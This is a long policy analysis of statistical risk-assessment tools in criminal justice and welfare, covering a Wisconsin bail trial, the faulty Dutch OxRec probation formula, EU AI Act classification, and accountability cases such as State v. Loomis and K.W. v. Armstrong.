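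### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The clearest evidence about what a score adds comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. The judge then chose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They could calculate the tool's recommendation even where the judge had not seen it.

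| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge disagreed with the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cash bail decisions | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation 70 per cent of the time without seeing it. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that officials are deferring to a tool, since they may have reached the same answer on their own. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points and left the overall rate of cash bail almost unchanged, so the tool affected which defendants had to pay bail more than it affected how many did.

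Showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to the rate of mistaken decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well without it, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person then missed court or committed a crime. An earlier analysis of preliminary data by Kosuke Imai and others, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had found suggestive evidence that the tool led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy for either sex.

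Following the tool automatically would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on many more people who did not need it without clearly preventing more missed hearings or crimes. For missed hearings, the results favour the judge as long as imposing cash bail needlessly is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without it. For violent crime, they favour the judge even when needless cash bail is only about a third as bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which they could say that the tool alone was better.

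This may not contradict the study of city judges, most of whom did worse than an algorithm, because the Dane County recommendation depends on more than the PSA's weights. A separate formula combines the three scores with local policy, including how much risk the county will accept. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, although only 18 per cent of the defendants missed court and 25 per cent were accused of a new crime. Many of its errors may therefore come from strict cut-offs, which a judge can improve on without being any better than the tool at telling which defendants are riskier.

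Most of the evidence from courts is several years old, and newer work has not overturned it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed studies up to 2025 and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found frequent overrides and little sign that judges rely on the tools too much. They also noted that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all American. The results might not carry over to a junior official with a large caseload, who has less independence than a judge.

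### Does human oversight excuse a flawed tool?

Governments often answer doubts about a tool by promising that a person will make the final decision. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, attacked this answer in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 such policies. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Policies permit governments to use flawed or controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
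2. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The promise of oversight nonetheless reassures officials and the public, and moves responsibility towards the person at the desk.
4. So oversight policies make flawed tools seem legitimate without fixing them.

Field studies can test the claim that people cannot provide the oversight. The city judges' results support it, since nine in ten made things worse when they overrode the score. The Dane County judge is a partial counterexample, having avoided many needless bail orders that the tool recommended. But that judge did no better with the tool than without it, which supports keeping the judge but gives little reason to keep the tool.

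Green's conclusion depends on oversight policies reassuring people, but this is harder to establish, and some judges in Virginia seem never to have been reassured.

Defenders of human discretion argue first that any list of factors is incomplete. A formula contains only facts that someone thought of in advance and that clerks record often enough for a model to learn from. Some cases depend on other facts, such as Ana's stay in hospital. Unless somebody has the power to act on such facts, the county will treat Ana as unreliable because she was ill.

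This argument is sound, but it justifies only a power to depart from the score in unusual cases. It does not show that officials will use the power well, and the judges who jailed people over an out-of-state address did not. Nor does it justify a weight that is wrong in ordinary cases. If the score adds 3 points for a missed court date that should count for 2, it is wrong for everyone who has missed court, and every judge would have to notice and correct the error each time. Virginia's judges did not manage this for youth, even though many of them plainly wanted to.

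A county can therefore accept both positions. It should let judges override the score, but it should not count that power in favour of the weights. Green proposes that an agency should show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before it may use either.

### Ways to organise the review

A county that wants better overrides can change the order in which the judge sees things, or decide which choices need an explanation.

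| Design | Likely benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides first, then sees the score | The judge's own view is on record, so the county can compare it with the score | Takes longer, and the judge may ignore the score |
| The judge must give reasons for departing | Discourages careless overrides | Makes following a wrong score the easy choice |
| The judge must give reasons for agreeing | Discourages automatic approval | Adds work in the cases where the score is right |

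Deciding first protects the judge from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, which experiments have found in professional judges. It also produces the records needed for the arithmetic. If the county keeps the judge's first view, the score and the final decision, it can see whether the judge changed the decision after seeing the score, although it will still lack outcomes for people in jail. The danger is that the score then makes no difference. In a 2019 laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people who received an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases.

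If officials override the score too often, the obvious remedy is to require them to give reasons. Six in ten of the Virginia judges thought that having to explain a refusal would lead to more alternative sentences, though two-thirds opposed such a rule. A 2013 order of the Kentucky Supreme Court required judges who set cash bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant to explain why in writing, but some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". Those phrases name the risks the tool was built to estimate but give no fact that it had missed.

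A more useful form would ask which fact the judge relied on and whether the score already included it. For Ana, the judge would write that she was in hospital and that the score counts her missed date but not the reason for it. If the same fact kept appearing on the forms, the county would have grounds to change its definition of a missed date, which would help defendants whose judges never asked why they were absent.

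Where officials nearly always agree with a tool, a duty to explain agreement makes more sense than a duty to explain departure. It removes the advantage of following the score without thought, but officials can copy stock phrases for either kind of explanation. None of the field studies described here tested such a rule. It would probably have done little in Virginia, where judges already departed in 39 per cent of cases.

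Structuring judges' decisions can matter more than explanations. New Jersey adopted the same PSA as Kentucky, and its pretrial jail population fell from almost nine thousand in 2016 to about five thousand at the end of 2018. Garrett and Monahan suggest that one reason may be New Jersey's decision framework, which sets out for judges what should follow from each score. Such a framework makes decisions consistent, which is only good if the weights and cut-offs are good.

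In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. It analyses the parties' submissions and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues as the final decision. The human arbitrator therefore reads a finished argument for one result before deciding, and that is probably harder to resist than a number.

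The usual argument for discretion is also weaker here, because in a dispute decided on documents the arbitrator has few facts that the software lacks. The arbitrator can still check the reasoning, for instance whether the draft gives a late delivery notice more weight than the contract allows. That requires reading the documents as well as the draft. To find out how much the review achieves, the Association could have some arbitrators reach a decision before they see the draft and compare their awards with the rest.

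Agencies still deciding whether to buy a tool have newer guidance. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a framework for assessing AI in March 2026. Its *Critical Case Studies* (2026), published in September, gives three worked examples, on software that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI for public defenders, and tools that classify state prisoners. The examples concern hypothetical uses, so they show how to reason about oversight but give no evidence of how well it works. They treat an agency's capacity for oversight as one factor that should affect its decision, along with the tool's purpose, its data and the people it affects. An agency with too few trained staff to review the results would therefore have a reason not to use a tool that another agency could use safely.

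Michigan's prison department planned to start testing a new classification system in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026, as Cartwright reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (2026). A prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move and which training courses he can take. The department expects its predictions of violence to become about 30 per cent more accurate, but it did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at that figure or whether staff can override the result. If they can, the pilot is a good opportunity to have them record the level they would choose before they see the system's result. The department could then find out whether overrides help before it extends the system to the rest of its roughly 32,000 prisoners.

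## The Dutch probation tool OxRec: wrong weights in use from 2018

Dutch prosecutors and judges can ask the probation service for advice about a suspect or offender, for example on which conditions would lower the risk of another offence. From 2018 until early 2026, probation staff had to fill in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, every time they gave such advice. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year. In an internal note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), Dutch justice officials wrote that the advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

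On 12 February 2026, the Justice and Security Inspectorate, which supervises the service, published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (*High-Risk Use of Algorithms*; Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The inspectors had read the program code and found that the software had never applied the published formula correctly. They also found problems under the other three kinds of validation (prediction, population and law).

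### Swedish weights for Dutch offenders

OxRec uses thirteen factors. Seven describe a person's background: sex, age, marital status, education, employment, income and a neighbourhood score. Three concern crime and punishment: time in detention, whether the current offence was violent, and whether an earlier one was. The other three are alcohol abuse, drug abuse and mental health problems. The tool gives percentages for any reoffending and for violent reoffending, within one year and within two. It rates the risk of any reoffending as low below 30 per cent and high above 50. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 per cent.

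Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016) derived the weights in *Prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*. They fitted a Cox regression, which relates each factor to how soon people reoffend, to the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. In the formula for violence, drug abuse adds 0.4117 to a person's total and being a woman subtracts 1.364.

Before adopting the tool, the probation service asked its developers to test it on Dutch records from 2011 and 2012. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) analysed 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation. The AUC for violent reoffending within two years was 0.68 in both groups. The Inspectorate rates this "limited" and compares it with 0.75 in Sweden.

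The percentages were also much too high for the Netherlands, where 44 per cent of released prisoners reoffended within two years, compared with 59 per cent in Sweden. In England, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues found that the tool underestimated reoffending until they updated it (*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, 2023). OxRec's percentages evidently need adjusting before they are used in another country.

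For the Netherlands, Fazel and colleagues adjusted the formula but kept the Swedish weights. Let T be the sum of a person's weights. The two versions of the formula for any reoffending by a released prisoner within two years are:

Sweden: probability = 1 − 0.2857^E, where E = e^T

Netherlands: probability = 1 − 0.4450^E, where E = e^(0.8604 × (T − 0.0392))

A prisoner whose weights add up to 0 has a risk of 71.4 per cent under the Swedish formula and 54.3 per cent under the Dutch one. If the weights add up to −1, the figures are 36.9 and 28.2 per cent. The adjustment shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so drug abuse counts for as much relative to age as it did in Sweden. Because the adjustment also leaves prisoners in the same order of risk, it cannot improve the AUC.

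Fazel and colleagues considered new weights unnecessary because the adjusted formula predicted about the right number of reoffenders. But they warned that such an adjustment would not be enough if individual factors had very different effects in the new country. The Inspectorate thinks the service should have had the weights refitted, either during the Dutch test or later with the data it had collected since 2018. The Inspectorate has the better argument, since the predicted total can be correct even when the weights are too high for some factors and too low for others. Nobody has tried refitting, however, and it might have changed little.

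### Three faults in the software

The developers made separate Dutch formulas for people leaving prison and people on probation, because those on probation reoffend less. In their test, 28 per cent of people on probation reoffended within two years, against 44 per cent of the prisoners. EenVandaag's Dutch news report *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) gives more recent figures with a similar gap, with nearly half of former prisoners reoffending, against about 34 per cent of people given community service or supervision.

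The probation service's software swapped the two formulas, so it overstated the risk for people who had not been detained and understated it for those who had. According to Fazel and colleagues, very few people on probation had a predicted risk of any reoffending above 50 per cent under the right formula. A "high" rating should therefore have been rare for someone who had not been in prison.

The swap changed the percentages but left the people in each group in the same order, so an AUC calculated separately for each group would not have revealed it. A calibration check or working out one prisoner's score by hand would have revealed it.

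A second fault partly cancelled the first. The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them. They made up 76 per cent of the released prisoners in the Dutch test.

This made it risky to put the formulas back in their places without also fixing the six-month rule, because most prisoners would then start to get the wrong formula. The government's response to the Inspectorate, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), reports that the service repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and had made "a few" changes to the software. It does not mention a repair of the six-month rule.

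The third fault affected a single weight, the one for drug abuse. For any reoffending, the published weight is 0.571, but the software used 0.512. The Dutch formula multiplies this difference of 0.059 by 0.8604, which reduces it to about 0.051. Since e^−0.051 is about 0.95, the exponent E is 5 per cent too small for a drug user. The software's probability that a drug user will not reoffend is therefore the correct probability raised to the power 0.95. If the correct probability is 0.49, the software produces about 0.508, so the predicted risk of reoffending drops from 51 to 49.2 per cent.

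| Correct risk for a drug user | Risk with the wrong weight | Change of category |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 29.7% | medium to low |
| 40% | 38.5% | none |
| 51% | 49.2% | high to medium |
| 70% | 68.2% | none |

These figures use the prisoners' formula and leave out the other faults. The error is at most 1.9 percentage points, and it changes the category only for drug users whose correct risk is just above a cut-off, between 30 and 31.3 per cent or between 50 and 51.8 per cent. The error is small compared with the swap, but it affected every drug user whom the service scored for any reoffending.

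### Factors that the Dutch version dropped or redefined

The Swedish formula had two more factors, migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch version leaves out migration background because the constitution forbids distinctions by ethnicity. The developers gave everyone 30.75 per cent of its weight, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. This produced the 0.0392 in the Dutch formula. They did not refit the formula without the factor.

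The weight for a migration background is −0.1275, so in the Swedish formula having one lowers the predicted risk, given the other factors. If a prisoner with a migration background would have a risk of 50 per cent with the factor counted in full in the Dutch formula, counting only 30.75 per cent of the weight raises that risk to 52.7 per cent. For a prisoner without a migration background, the risk falls from 50 to 48.8 per cent. Leaving the factor out this way therefore slightly raised the scores of the group that the constitutional rule protects.

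This strengthens the case for refitting the weights, but it does not mean the service should have kept migration background as a factor. Keeping it would have been direct discrimination, and the Swedish association may not hold in the Netherlands. The Swedish analysis set the weights of neighbourhood and income in a model that also included migration background. If Swedes with a migration background more often lived in poor neighbourhoods, a model without that factor would probably give neighbourhood a smaller weight.

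The Dutch records had no data on severe mental illness, so the formula scores everyone as not having it. The Inspectorate accepts this method for testing a tool on a whole population but objects to using it for individual scores. A probation officer who knows that a client has psychoses cannot enter this, so the tool underestimates that client's risk.

The definitions of eleven of the thirteen factors also changed. The Swedish study counted people as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff also count voluntary work and caring for children, so a parent at home with a toddler gets the weight that the developers calculated for people in paid work. Fazel and colleagues had also used rough substitutes in the Dutch test, such as a note that someone was "drinking a lot" in place of a diagnosis of alcohol disorder. They suggested that such differences might explain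 part of the lower AUC and recommended more precise definitions for real use.

### What the 21 per cent measures

The Inspectorate estimated the combined effect of the software faults and the two missing factors by comparing the service's version of the formula with the one the developers had intended.

| Category from the service's version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
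| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

OxRec's estimated risk of any reoffending was too low in 75 per cent of cases, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and too high in the rest, by 6.2 points on average. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending were much smaller because the two formulas that the software had swapped are more alike for violence.

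The Inspectorate's summary describes the 21 per cent as a share of "cases", and its press release, reposted in Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, refers to about a quarter of recommendations. Appendix B of the report shows that the cases are combinations of answers, not people. The inspectors generated every possible combination, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each one both ways. Each combination counts equally, whether it describes thousands of real offenders or none, so it would be a mistake to multiply 21 per cent by 43,500 to get about 9,000 wrong categories a year.

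The direction of the errors may also differ among real people. Most of the tool's categories for time in detention are for six months or more, so most of the simulated combinations probably describe people detained that long, whose risk the swap understated. In the Dutch test sample, only about 13 per cent of people had been detained for six months or more, while 41 per cent were on probation. In such a population, the swap would overstate about three times as many people's risk as it understated. The missing mental illness factor and the low drug weight would instead lower the risk estimates, and the service's present clients may differ from a sample from 2011 and 2012. Still, although the simulated estimates were mostly too low, those for the service's clients may have been mostly too high.

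The simulation also treats the intended formula as correct, so it leaves out any errors from the changed definitions or from old Swedish weights that no longer fit.

The Inspectorate did not investigate how the scores affected the service's advice, or what prosecutors and courts did with that advice. It found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec, all referring to the risk of any reoffending, but courts publish only some of their judgments. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Van Bruggen, 2026), the responsible state secretary, Claudia van Bruggen, told parliament that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the advice, let alone court decisions, because the advice rested on human judgment that cannot be reconstructed.

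Van Bruggen is probably right about the advice, but the service could recalculate the scores if it still has the answers that staff entered. It could run them through the correct formula and count how many people got the wrong category. It could then look at what each court wrote about the risk, starting with the 97 judgments. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received an unfairly heavy punishment because of algorithms. Van Bruggen answered no, but that is weak reassurance because nobody has checked.

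### Why the staff did not notice

Probation officers filled in OxRec as part of a longer assessment covering nine areas, including housing, money, friends and attitude. They could depart from the score if they gave reasons. The service described the tool as a "mirror" for officers' judgment and said in its training material that the score did not replace that judgment.

In 2023 and 2024, the officers' final judgment matched the OxRec category 78 per cent of the time. As the Wisconsin bail trial showed, high agreement does not prove that people are deferring to a tool. The Inspectorate acknowledges that nobody can tell what the officers would have concluded without it. Its other evidence is more informative:

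- The software showed the score as the last step and then immediately asked for the final judgment, which invites anchoring. It also copied the score into the report automatically.
- Officers could not see the weights, although the developers had published them. For three other tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, officers do see the points for each answer.
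- A training podcast told officers not to set OxRec aside, because their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin.
- Five officers gave interviews. Some said that the score counted as much as their own estimate, that it saved them thinking, or that it could settle a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could certainly depart from the score.

The Inspectorate also cites a Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study of how much each part of the assessment affected the final judgment. The OxRec score and the criminal record most influenced judgments about reoffending in general, though the researchers did not consider OxRec decisive. The OxRec score was the most influential factor in judgments about violent reoffending.

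For cases where OxRec rated the risk "low" and the officer judged it "medium", the same podcast suggested checking whether the score was only one or two percentage points below the cut-off and adjusting the professional judgment accordingly. In the Inspectorate's simulation, the average error for any reoffending was about 5 points, so officers were learning to attach meaning to differences smaller than the average error.

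Officers cannot fairly be blamed for missing those mistakes. An officer who saw 36 per cent for a client had no way to know that the formula should have given 30. Officers often never learn whether their clients reoffend, which was one of the service's reasons for using a tool. An attentive officer might have suspected that people outside prison were scoring too high, but could not have confirmed it without seeing outcomes or the weights. Human review of single cases is therefore a poor way to find an error that affects everyone.

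The service had not made any single person or committee responsible for maintaining the tool, which included finding such errors. Knowledge about algorithms was scattered across its three organisations, and their directors decided on changes after ad hoc advice. The service had too few software tests to detect the faults and no schedule for revalidating the tool. It had also not done the privacy risk assessment that European data protection law requires for this kind of profiling.

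### Neighbourhood and income as proxies

The formula no longer included migration background, but it still included two possible proxies for it. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because many people with a migration background live in the same districts. The probation service replied that its version did not ask about ethnicity. The minister told parliament that the score selected people by socio-economic status and not by origin. Neither the service nor the minister addressed whether the score works as a proxy for migration background.

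The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its standards, a public body may use such a factor in risk profiling only under strict conditions, including that the factor substantially improves the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that the benefits outweigh the harm.

In its reply to Van Dijck, the service had defended using neighbourhood as a factor by saying that a better or worse neighbourhood changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. If so, the factor does little harm to most people, but it can hardly improve the predictions substantially either, which weakens the service's case for using it. Nobody has measured the effect of income. The Inspectorate concluded that the current use of both factors is prohibited because the service had not met the conditions.

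The government has been more cautious. Van Bruggen told parliament that the service would investigate and would remove a factor only if it makes an unjustified distinction. In the same answers to Coenradie, the state secretary agreed that ignoring factors such as income, education and neighbourhood could make the estimates less realistic. This concern is fair in general, but the service can test it by refitting the formula without the two factors and comparing the results. Until then, the legal burden is on the service, since it wants to use them.

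### Is OxRec artificial intelligence?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets strict requirements for systems that help law enforcement assess the risk that someone will offend, including requirements for data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. If OxRec is an AI system under the Act, the probation service has until 2 August 2030 to meet most of them. The deadline is late because the tool was already in use.

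The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, *may* adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. The Inspectorate agreed that the weights have not changed since 2016 but replied that the word "may" makes adapting optional. The Inspectorate is clearly right on this point, and most machine-learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them.

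The harder issue is inference. The Inspectorate's argument runs:

1. A system that learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs has the required capacity to infer.
2. The developers obtained OxRec's weights by fitting a model to data on Swedish prisoners whose later offences were known.
3. So OxRec infers, and since it meets the other parts of the definition, it is an AI system.

It reached the opposite conclusion about the Static-99R, one of the three tools for sexual offences, because people devised that tool's rules. The Static-99R adds up points for ten factors, such as age and earlier convictions.

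Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (*What Falls under the AI Act?*), find the reasoning about OxRec persuasive at first sight but not conclusive. One of the two objections they consider is that the European Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They reject this objection because no rule of thumb could reproduce what OxRec does with its many factors.

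The other objection is that OxRec is ordinary statistics. In a Cox regression, people decide which factors to include and how they combine, and the computer calculates only the weights. A neural network can also find combinations by itself, for example that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that this difference does not separate statistics from machine learning. Naive Bayes, which is common in spam filters, also estimates only weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists call it machine learning. It is better to distinguish the two by purpose, since statisticians traditionally want to explain relationships, while machine learning is used to predict new cases. By that standard OxRec belongs with machine learning. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could rule that "inference" requires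 more than fitting weights.

Bijlsma and colleagues are more critical of the line between OxRec and the Static-99R. The Act excludes systems based on rules defined only by people, but they read this exclusion as covering simple software, such as a database filter. The Static-99R also rests on statistical research. Its developers looked for the factors most closely associated with sexual reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points.

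The Inspectorate's distinction resembles the one between learned and chosen weights, and it has some logic, because a person who sets a number can be asked for a reason. But if it were a legal boundary, a developer could easily get around it by fitting a model, rounding the results to whole points and presenting the table as a set of human rules. The PSA, the American bail tool, came about in much this way. The distinction is also a poor guide to which tools need checking. The only Dutch test of the Static-99R used data from 1995 to 2002, and the Inspectorate found no Dutch validation of the other two sexual offence tools.

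Bijlsma and colleagues do not settle how broadly to read "inference". A broad reading could bring everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals within the definition, while a narrow one could leave people without the Act's protection in criminal risk assessment, which the Act expressly classifies as high-risk.

If OxRec does count as AI, its human review also matters legally. The Act bans systems that use profiling alone to predict whether a person will offend. In the Inspectorate's view, the ban does not cover OxRec because a probation officer makes the final estimate. The tool's legality would then depend on a review that the Inspectorate considers at risk of becoming a formality.

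### The pause and what has happened since

The Inspectorate told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The service repaired the swap that autumn, but it kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Van Bruggen said the delay was due to the need to prepare new working arrangements for the many officers affected. The delay is understandable because OxRec was built into every report, but for several months officers used a formula that their directors knew was faulty.

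During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, using the structured questionnaire and, for example, a second opinion from a colleague. The sexual offence tools remain in use. The ministry believes OxRec makes advice more efficient and consistent, so it wants the tool back in use once the service has made all the improvements. The service has promised to first carry out a full check of the software, draw up a protocol for evaluating its risk tools and investigate the two likely proxies.

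The government expected to report on progress to parliament in autumn 2026. By early December there appeared to be no public news of that report or of OxRec's return. Officers now record their judgments without seeing a score, so the service can later check whether those judgments really are no better than chance.

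## Who answers for the weights, and to whom

OxRec's faults lasted about seven years, partly because nobody in the Dutch probation service had the job of looking after its weights. Researchers derived the weights from Swedish records, programmers put them into software, directors adopted the tool, and officers signed the advice that went to court. All of them contributed to the scores, yet it is hard to say who should answer for the wrong drug weight. Different people can hold different parts of accountability.

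### Four parts of accountability

Somebody *chose* the weight, either by picking the number or by picking the data and the target from which a computer calculated it. Somebody may have to *explain* it to the people it affects or to a court. Somebody may be able to *change* it for every later case, which an override does not do. And somebody may *bear the consequences* if it is wrong, by paying compensation, losing a contract or having a decision reversed. Ana also suffers if her 3 points are wrong, because she has to report every week, but that does not make her accountable for them.

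When an agency buys a risk tool, the parts usually divide like this:

| | Chose the weight | Has to explain it | Can change it | Bears the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Mainly to customers and other researchers | Yes, in the next version | Lost reputation and sales |
| Software supplier | No, unless it copies a number wrongly | Only as far as its contract requires | Only on the agency's instructions | Claims under the contract |
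| Agency | Chose the tool and often the cut-offs | Yes, to courts, the legislature and the public | If the contract and the law allow it | Lawsuits, at public expense |
| Reviewing official | No | Has to explain the advice, not the weight | No, can only override the score | Complaints and discipline |
| Judge | No | Has to explain the decision, not the weight | No, but can disregard the score | Reversal on appeal and, in some states, defeat at an election |

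No row in the table has all four. The agency comes closest, but it has to explain a number that it did not choose and may not understand. The developer understands the number but has no duty to the defendant. An agency can reduce this problem by fitting its own weights, or by buying only tools whose contracts let it publish and change the weights.

### Does a signature make someone accountable?

A common answer to the divided table is that whoever signs the decision is accountable for everything behind it, including the weights. The reasoning has three steps:

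1. The law gives the power to decide to the person who signs, not to the developer.
2. Anyone who uses that power adopts whatever the decision rests on.
3. So the signer is accountable for the weights behind the score.

This has advantages for the person affected. Ana's lawyer knows which judge made the order and which court hears the appeal, and does not have to find out who ran a regression five years ago in another state. The judge cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the computer. A judge who expects to answer for the score also has a reason to ask how it works before relying on it.

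In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects to this way of assigning responsibility. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for it despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. The light on their panel indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close. Probation officers who could not see OxRec's weights were in much the same position.

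Elish's examples are accidents, and the legal cases only partly fit the pattern. The Dutch inspectors criticised how the service was run and did not single out individual officers. In Idaho, people whose disability budgets had fallen sued the head of the department, not the assessors who had filled in the forms. The objection is still right about what a signer can fairly answer for. The second step is too broad, because people can adopt a result without learning how it was produced. A judge can be accountable for relying on a score, even one that nobody will explain, but cannot sensibly answer for Ana's 3 not being a 2 without some way to learn where the 3 came from.

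### Secret weights in *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him a high risk. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* quotes the judge in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the tool's scientific validity while its maker kept the workings secret.

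The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis had been able to check the answers and public records that went into his score, and that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court did set limits. Judges may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they have to name other factors that support the sentence independently. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

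- The maker has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation for Wisconsin.
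- The developers designed it for the prison department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings are accurate but of little use to a judge. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin does not learn whether its scores there are too high or too low, or by how much. The judge has to allow for possible errors in a tool whose workings the maker keeps secret, which is close to what Elish describes. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had denied the maker's request to file a brief.

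Brookings finds a paradox in the ruling. If a judge may use a secret score only when the sentence would be the same without it, the score serves no purpose, but if it can affect the sentence, the defendant's complaint about secrecy needs an answer. Comparing the score to a second opinion doesn't resolve this, because a second opinion that confirms the first is worth having only if it might have disagreed. The judge in the Wisconsin bail trial agreed with a different tool more often after seeing its recommendation, which suggests that scores can affect decisions.

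A Kansas defendant, John Walls, made a narrower demand and won. He had seen only a cover page summarising his LSI-R scores, and the state refused to show him the questions, his answers and the points for each. The Kansas Court of Appeals ruled that this left him unable to challenge the accuracy of the information that had determined his probation conditions, and sent the case back for resentencing. Together, the two cases support a right to check what went into the score, but neither entitles a defendant to the reasoning behind the weights.

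### A formula that cut disability budgets in Idaho

The fullest court record of a dispute about weights comes from *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an ongoing lawsuit that adults with developmental disabilities brought against Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare in January 2012. The plaintiffs qualify for care in an institution but live at home or in the community with help such as nursing, transport and support with daily living. Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for this help. Idaho's Medicaid programme for this help had 3,288 participants in July 2013.

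An independent assessor visits each participant every year and records the answers on a form of about six pages. The Department's software then calculates a budget. It starts from a constant and adds or subtracts a sum of money for each answer, so every weight in the formula is an amount in dollars. For one plaintiff, K.C., the calculation for 2011–12 began like this:

$24,476.75 (constant) − $3,190.68 (age) + $8,881.87 (living situation) = $30,167.94

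Further amounts were added or subtracted for her other needs. The participant then drew up a plan of services that could cost no more than the final figure.

In July 2011 the Department changed the formula. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (9th Cir. 2015), it altered the weights and dropped some variables, including whether the person needed help with mobility. It also cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The Department's stated aim was to take account of where people lived, but the court could not tell from the record exactly how the changes did this. The $30,488.90 drop in the constant need not lower a budget by the same amount, since other weights can offset it. The new amount for K.C.'s living situation offset less than a third of the drop.

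Many participants' budgets fell that autumn. The notices gave the new amount and mentioned the assessment but did not explain the cut, so someone whose condition was the same could not have guessed that the formula had changed. The Department at first called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. A temporary order in February 2012 restored the original plaintiffs' services, and in 2014 the trial court extended the protection to everyone in the programme.

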